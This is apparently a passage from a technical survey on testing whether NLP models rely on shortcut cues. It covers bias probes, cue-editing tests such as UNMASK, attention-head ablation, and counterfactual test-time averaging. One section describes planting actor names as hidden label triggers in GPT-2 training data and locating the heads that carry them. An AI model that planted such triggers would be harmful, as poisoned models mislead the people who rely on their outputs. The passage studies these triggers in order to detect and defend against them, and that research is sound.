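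The probes' training data caused most of this. Self-references such as "I" and "my" are unrelated to sentiment in ordinary product reviews. When Klein made the two correlate in the training data, adding or removing a self-reference shifted the sentiment score of equally accurate probes on Qwen by 11% to 22% of the gap between classes. With uncorrelated training data, the consistent shift mostly disappeared. A probe for overlap should therefore be trained on data in which overlap doesn't predict the label. Language models judged whether the edits had changed only the intended attribute, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. The study measures what a probe's score tracks in the text, not what the model does with that information.

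*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) is about the opposite result, a probe that finds nothing. It models texts about two demographic groups as two normally distributed clusters of vectors. A share $\alpha$ of the texts carries a demographic marker such as "he" or "she", and the rest are neutral and lie halfway between the clusters. If $s$ is the distance between the clusters in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, the best possible AUROC is

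$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

AUROC compares one text from each group, and the formula's terms cover the cases in which both, one or neither has a marker. If 30% of texts are marked, even infinitely distant clusters give an AUROC of only 0.755, because the probe does no better than chance when neither text has a marker. In that case, a low score reflects how few texts are marked and is not evidence that the model ignores gender. On six open-weight models, a single measurement on fully marked text was enough for the formula to predict how the AUROC changed with $\alpha$.

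The theory also gives the smallest share of marked texts that a test on $n$ texts can reliably detect. This share is about $5.1/(s\sqrt n)$ for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. At $s=1$, about half the texts must be marked in a test on 100 texts, but only about one in twenty in a test on 10,000.

Neutral texts don't dilute the results for word overlap, since each pair either has it or doesn't, but sample size is still a problem. By the same reasoning, a probe for the subsequence cue on Mendelson and Belinkov's 154 test pairs would need a true AUROC of about 0.62 before researchers could reliably distinguish it from guessing.

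### Editing the cue in the input

The most direct test of reliance is to change the cue in the text without changing the correct label, then compare the model's predictions before and after. This needs no probe and no access to the model's vectors, but it is hard to make edits that change only the cue.

Ravuru and Srivastava automated this in UNMASK, which also searches for the cues. GPT-4o reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for a sentence pair. It proposed 625 patterns on MultiNLI. After removing duplicates and faulty code, UNMASK keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data and selects ten of them. GPT-4o then rewrites pairs to remove a pattern without changing the label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label without seeing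 the intended one. A cue counts as verified if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

The table gives the ten patterns. The drops are averages over three training runs, apparently of BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Edited pairs | Average drop (points) | Verified in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 106 | 15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
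| More than half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 188 | 13.2 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 141 | 11.4 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 93 | 11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 152 | 8.6 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 421 | 7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
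| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

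Six patterns passed in both models, but three of them are versions of the same shortcut, word overlap. When a pair contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so each drop is an upper bound on the effect of one pattern.

Imperfect edits could also account for part of the drops. A human reviewer checked 50 edited inference pairs and found that five no longer clearly had the original label, mostly because an entailment or contradiction had become closer to neutral. A model that correctly responded to such a change would appear to rely on the cue. If all five edits had moved the probability from 1 to 0, they alone would have produced a 10-point drop, but they were borderline cases, so their actual contribution is probably much smaller.

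The tenth pattern shows how a test can miss a model's reliance on a cue. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model exploits this pattern. Its average drop of 7.4 points is larger than two of the drops they accept as evidence of reliance, but it comes from only 27 pairs. By their own estimate, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result is weak evidence that the models don't use the pattern.

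They also ran the edits on debiased versions of BERT. Product of experts improved accuracy on HANS but reduced the response to the edits by only 52% on average, with large differences between runs. Deep feature reweighting reduced the response by 62%, but that model's accuracy on its worst group in MultiNLI fell from 62.1% to 37.9%, so a smaller response to a cue does not imply a better model.

Editing a cue out of the text and erasing it from the model's vectors can give opposite results about whether the model relies on it. UNMASK found that words such as "stupid" and "superb" predicted the label in film reviews, but removing them while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's predictions by less than a point on average, and none of the eight patterns tested passed this editing test. Using LEACE to erase the same patterns from BERT's vectors cut accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. The results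 probably differ because a review has many other signs of its sentiment, so editing a few words has little effect, while the erased directions carried the sentiment itself.

Edits can verify that a model uses a cue, but a person still has to decide whether the model should use it. For toxic comments, insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, and removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so the model's reliance on them is not necessarily a shortcut.

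### Switching off attention heads

Researchers can also look for the parts of a model that carry a cue. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They planted one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When about 0.3% of the training reviews contained the names, inserting the negative actor's name into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84.1% to 54.3%, and inserting the positive actor's name into negative reviews lowered accuracy on them from 69.9% to 33.4%.

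To find out how the model used the planted name, the researchers ran it on a review containing that name and on a copy with a neutral name. They then replaced the activations of one component at a time in the first run with those from the second. A few attention heads in the last layers, which copy information from some words to others, had the largest direct effect on the answer. These heads attended to the planted name and pushed the prediction towards the label associated with it, using information that earlier layers had added to the name's representation.

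Copying the activations along this path from a review with the "bad" actor to one with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the loss on positive reviews. The path therefore accounts for a large part of the effect, and the rest comes through other paths.

Switching off the heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6 and hardly changed accuracy on the original reviews. The "bad" actor's name now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than a point, but the "good" actor's name still lowered it on negative reviews by about 11. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for heads that have been switched off. A model may therefore have been using a head even if disabling it leaves the predictions unchanged. Word overlap would be harder to trace this way than a name, because it is spread over many words in two sentences.

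### Changing the output without changing the model

A system's answers can stop depending on a cue even though the model inside it still uses the cue. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each input so that it appears once with every possible value of the cue, run the model on all the versions and average the predictions:

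$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s\, M(\tau(x,s))$$

Here $M$ is the model's predicted probability, $\tau(x,s)$ is the input edited to have cue value $s$, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. If the edits are perfect and the weights don't depend on the original cue, every version of an input produces the same set of edits and therefore the same answer.

Suppose a biography's content alone gives an 80% probability that the person is an attorney rather than a paralegal. The model has also learned that 95% of attorneys in its data are men and 95% of paralegals are women. If the cue and the content are independent given the occupation, the model predicts a 98.7% probability of attorney for the male version and 17.4% for the female version. Averaging the two predictions with equal weights gives 58%, whichever version the user supplied. This is too cautious compared with the 80% from content alone, but Matton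 and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, averaging with fixed weights always ranks inputs in the same order as the ideal prediction.

The method was tested on six language models fine-tuned on data with a 95% correlation between the cue and the label, which was reversed at test time. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the cue was the user's opinion. A version of the method that chooses its weights automatically raised the AUROC from 0.06 to 0.73 on the mathematics task and from 0.27 to 0.93 on the occupation task. Models trained on balanced data scored 0.69 on mathematics and 0.94 on occupations.

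The averaging method requires a known cue that has few possible values and can be edited reliably. A user's opinion is easy to replace, but changing word overlap means rewriting a sentence. The shortcut returns if someone skips the averaging, just as it does if someone omits a debiasing prompt.

### Claims and tests

The table matches five claims with the tests that support them. A false positive is a result that seems to support a claim even though the model still depends on a shortcut, and a false negative is a result that counts against a claim for a reason other than dependence on a shortcut.

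| Claim | Test | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on one challenge set | Accuracy on both halves of the set, over several training runs | The model now rejects most pairs with the cue, whether or not they are entailed | The set uses unusual grammar that hides a real improvement |
| Unaffected when the cue is edited | Paired edits that preserve the label, compared with edits that leave the cue in place | Too few pairs, or opposite changes that cancel out in the average | The edit also changes the label or makes the text harder |
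| Not used internally | Erasing the cue, or replacing the activations that carry it | The cue survives in nonlinear form, or other components take over | The erasure also removes evidence that the task needs |
| Not recoverable by retraining | New output layer trained on the original data, then the same tests again | The weight penalty is too strong for the new layer to pick up the cue | The new layer is worse in general, and its errors look like the shortcut |
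| No other shortcut in use | Edits and challenge sets for other cues, plus a search for unknown ones | Nobody thought of the cue that replaced the old one | Hard examples look like shortcut errors |

A model can satisfy the later of these claims without satisfying the earlier ones. With the averaging method, a model that uses the cue heavily can still pass the editing test. Subsampling made predictions from biographies fairer only until Orgad and colleagues retrained the output layer. BERT could stop following a targeted cue by switching to a second, planted cue.

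The table does not include probes because none of the five claims is about whether the model encodes the cue. A probe is the right test for the claim that the cue is harder to extract, and it can help researchers decide where to intervene.

### A large gain on HANS

Higher accuracy on HANS shows, by itself, only that a model makes fewer errors on HANS. If debiasing raised BERT's accuracy from 62% to 75%, that gain alone would not justify a paper's conclusion that the model "no longer relies on overlap".

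Separate results for the two halves of the set allow a slightly stronger claim. If accuracy fell from 98% to 82% on the entailed pairs and rose from 26% to 68% on the others, the share of pairs that the model labels as entailment fell from 86% to 57%. This would show that the model no longer labels nearly every overlapping pair as entailment. It would still get almost a third of the non-entailed pairs wrong, perhaps because of the overlap or difficult grammar.

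The paper makes a claim about reliance, so it needs to test the model on edited pairs. Take the premise "The lawyer thanked the judge before lunch" and the hypothesis "The lawyer thanked the judge". Changing the hypothesis to "The attorney expressed gratitude to the magistrate" removes most of the word overlap but keeps the entailment. The new words might make the pair harder, so the researchers should also test a version that uses them in both sentences, which restores the overlap. If the model is less confident only when the overlap is missing, the model still relies on overlap.

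A test also needs enough pairs to detect a small effect. In UNMASK's overlap tests, the change in probability had a standard deviation of roughly 30 to 40 points across pairs. With that much variation, detecting an average drop of 3 points with 80% power takes about 800 to 1,400 pairs. Finding no significant change in a test on 50 pairs therefore doesn't show that the model ignores overlap.

To show that the model doesn't use overlap internally, the researchers would have to replace activations from overlapping pairs with those from the edited versions and find no effect at any layer. They should also run this procedure on ordinary BERT to confirm that the procedure can detect the mechanism when there is one.

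To support a claim that the shortcut won't return, researchers need to freeze the encoder, train a new output layer on the original MultiNLI data, and test the model on HANS and the edited pairs again. Training another output layer on data in which overlap doesn't predict the label would show how much accuracy the model loses from the retraining itself. Even if the model passes, the result applies only to a frozen encoder, and fine-tuning the whole model could still bring the shortcut back.

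"The model now solves the task without shortcuts" is the hardest wording to justify. The researchers would need to compare the model's reliance on negation, hypothesis-only cues, length and low overlap before and after debiasing, and then search for cues that nobody has listed. UNMASK could help, but it finds only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would miss topic or writing style. The researchers could claim at most that they found no reliance on the cues they tested, and they would need to list those cues and the smallest effect each test could have detected.
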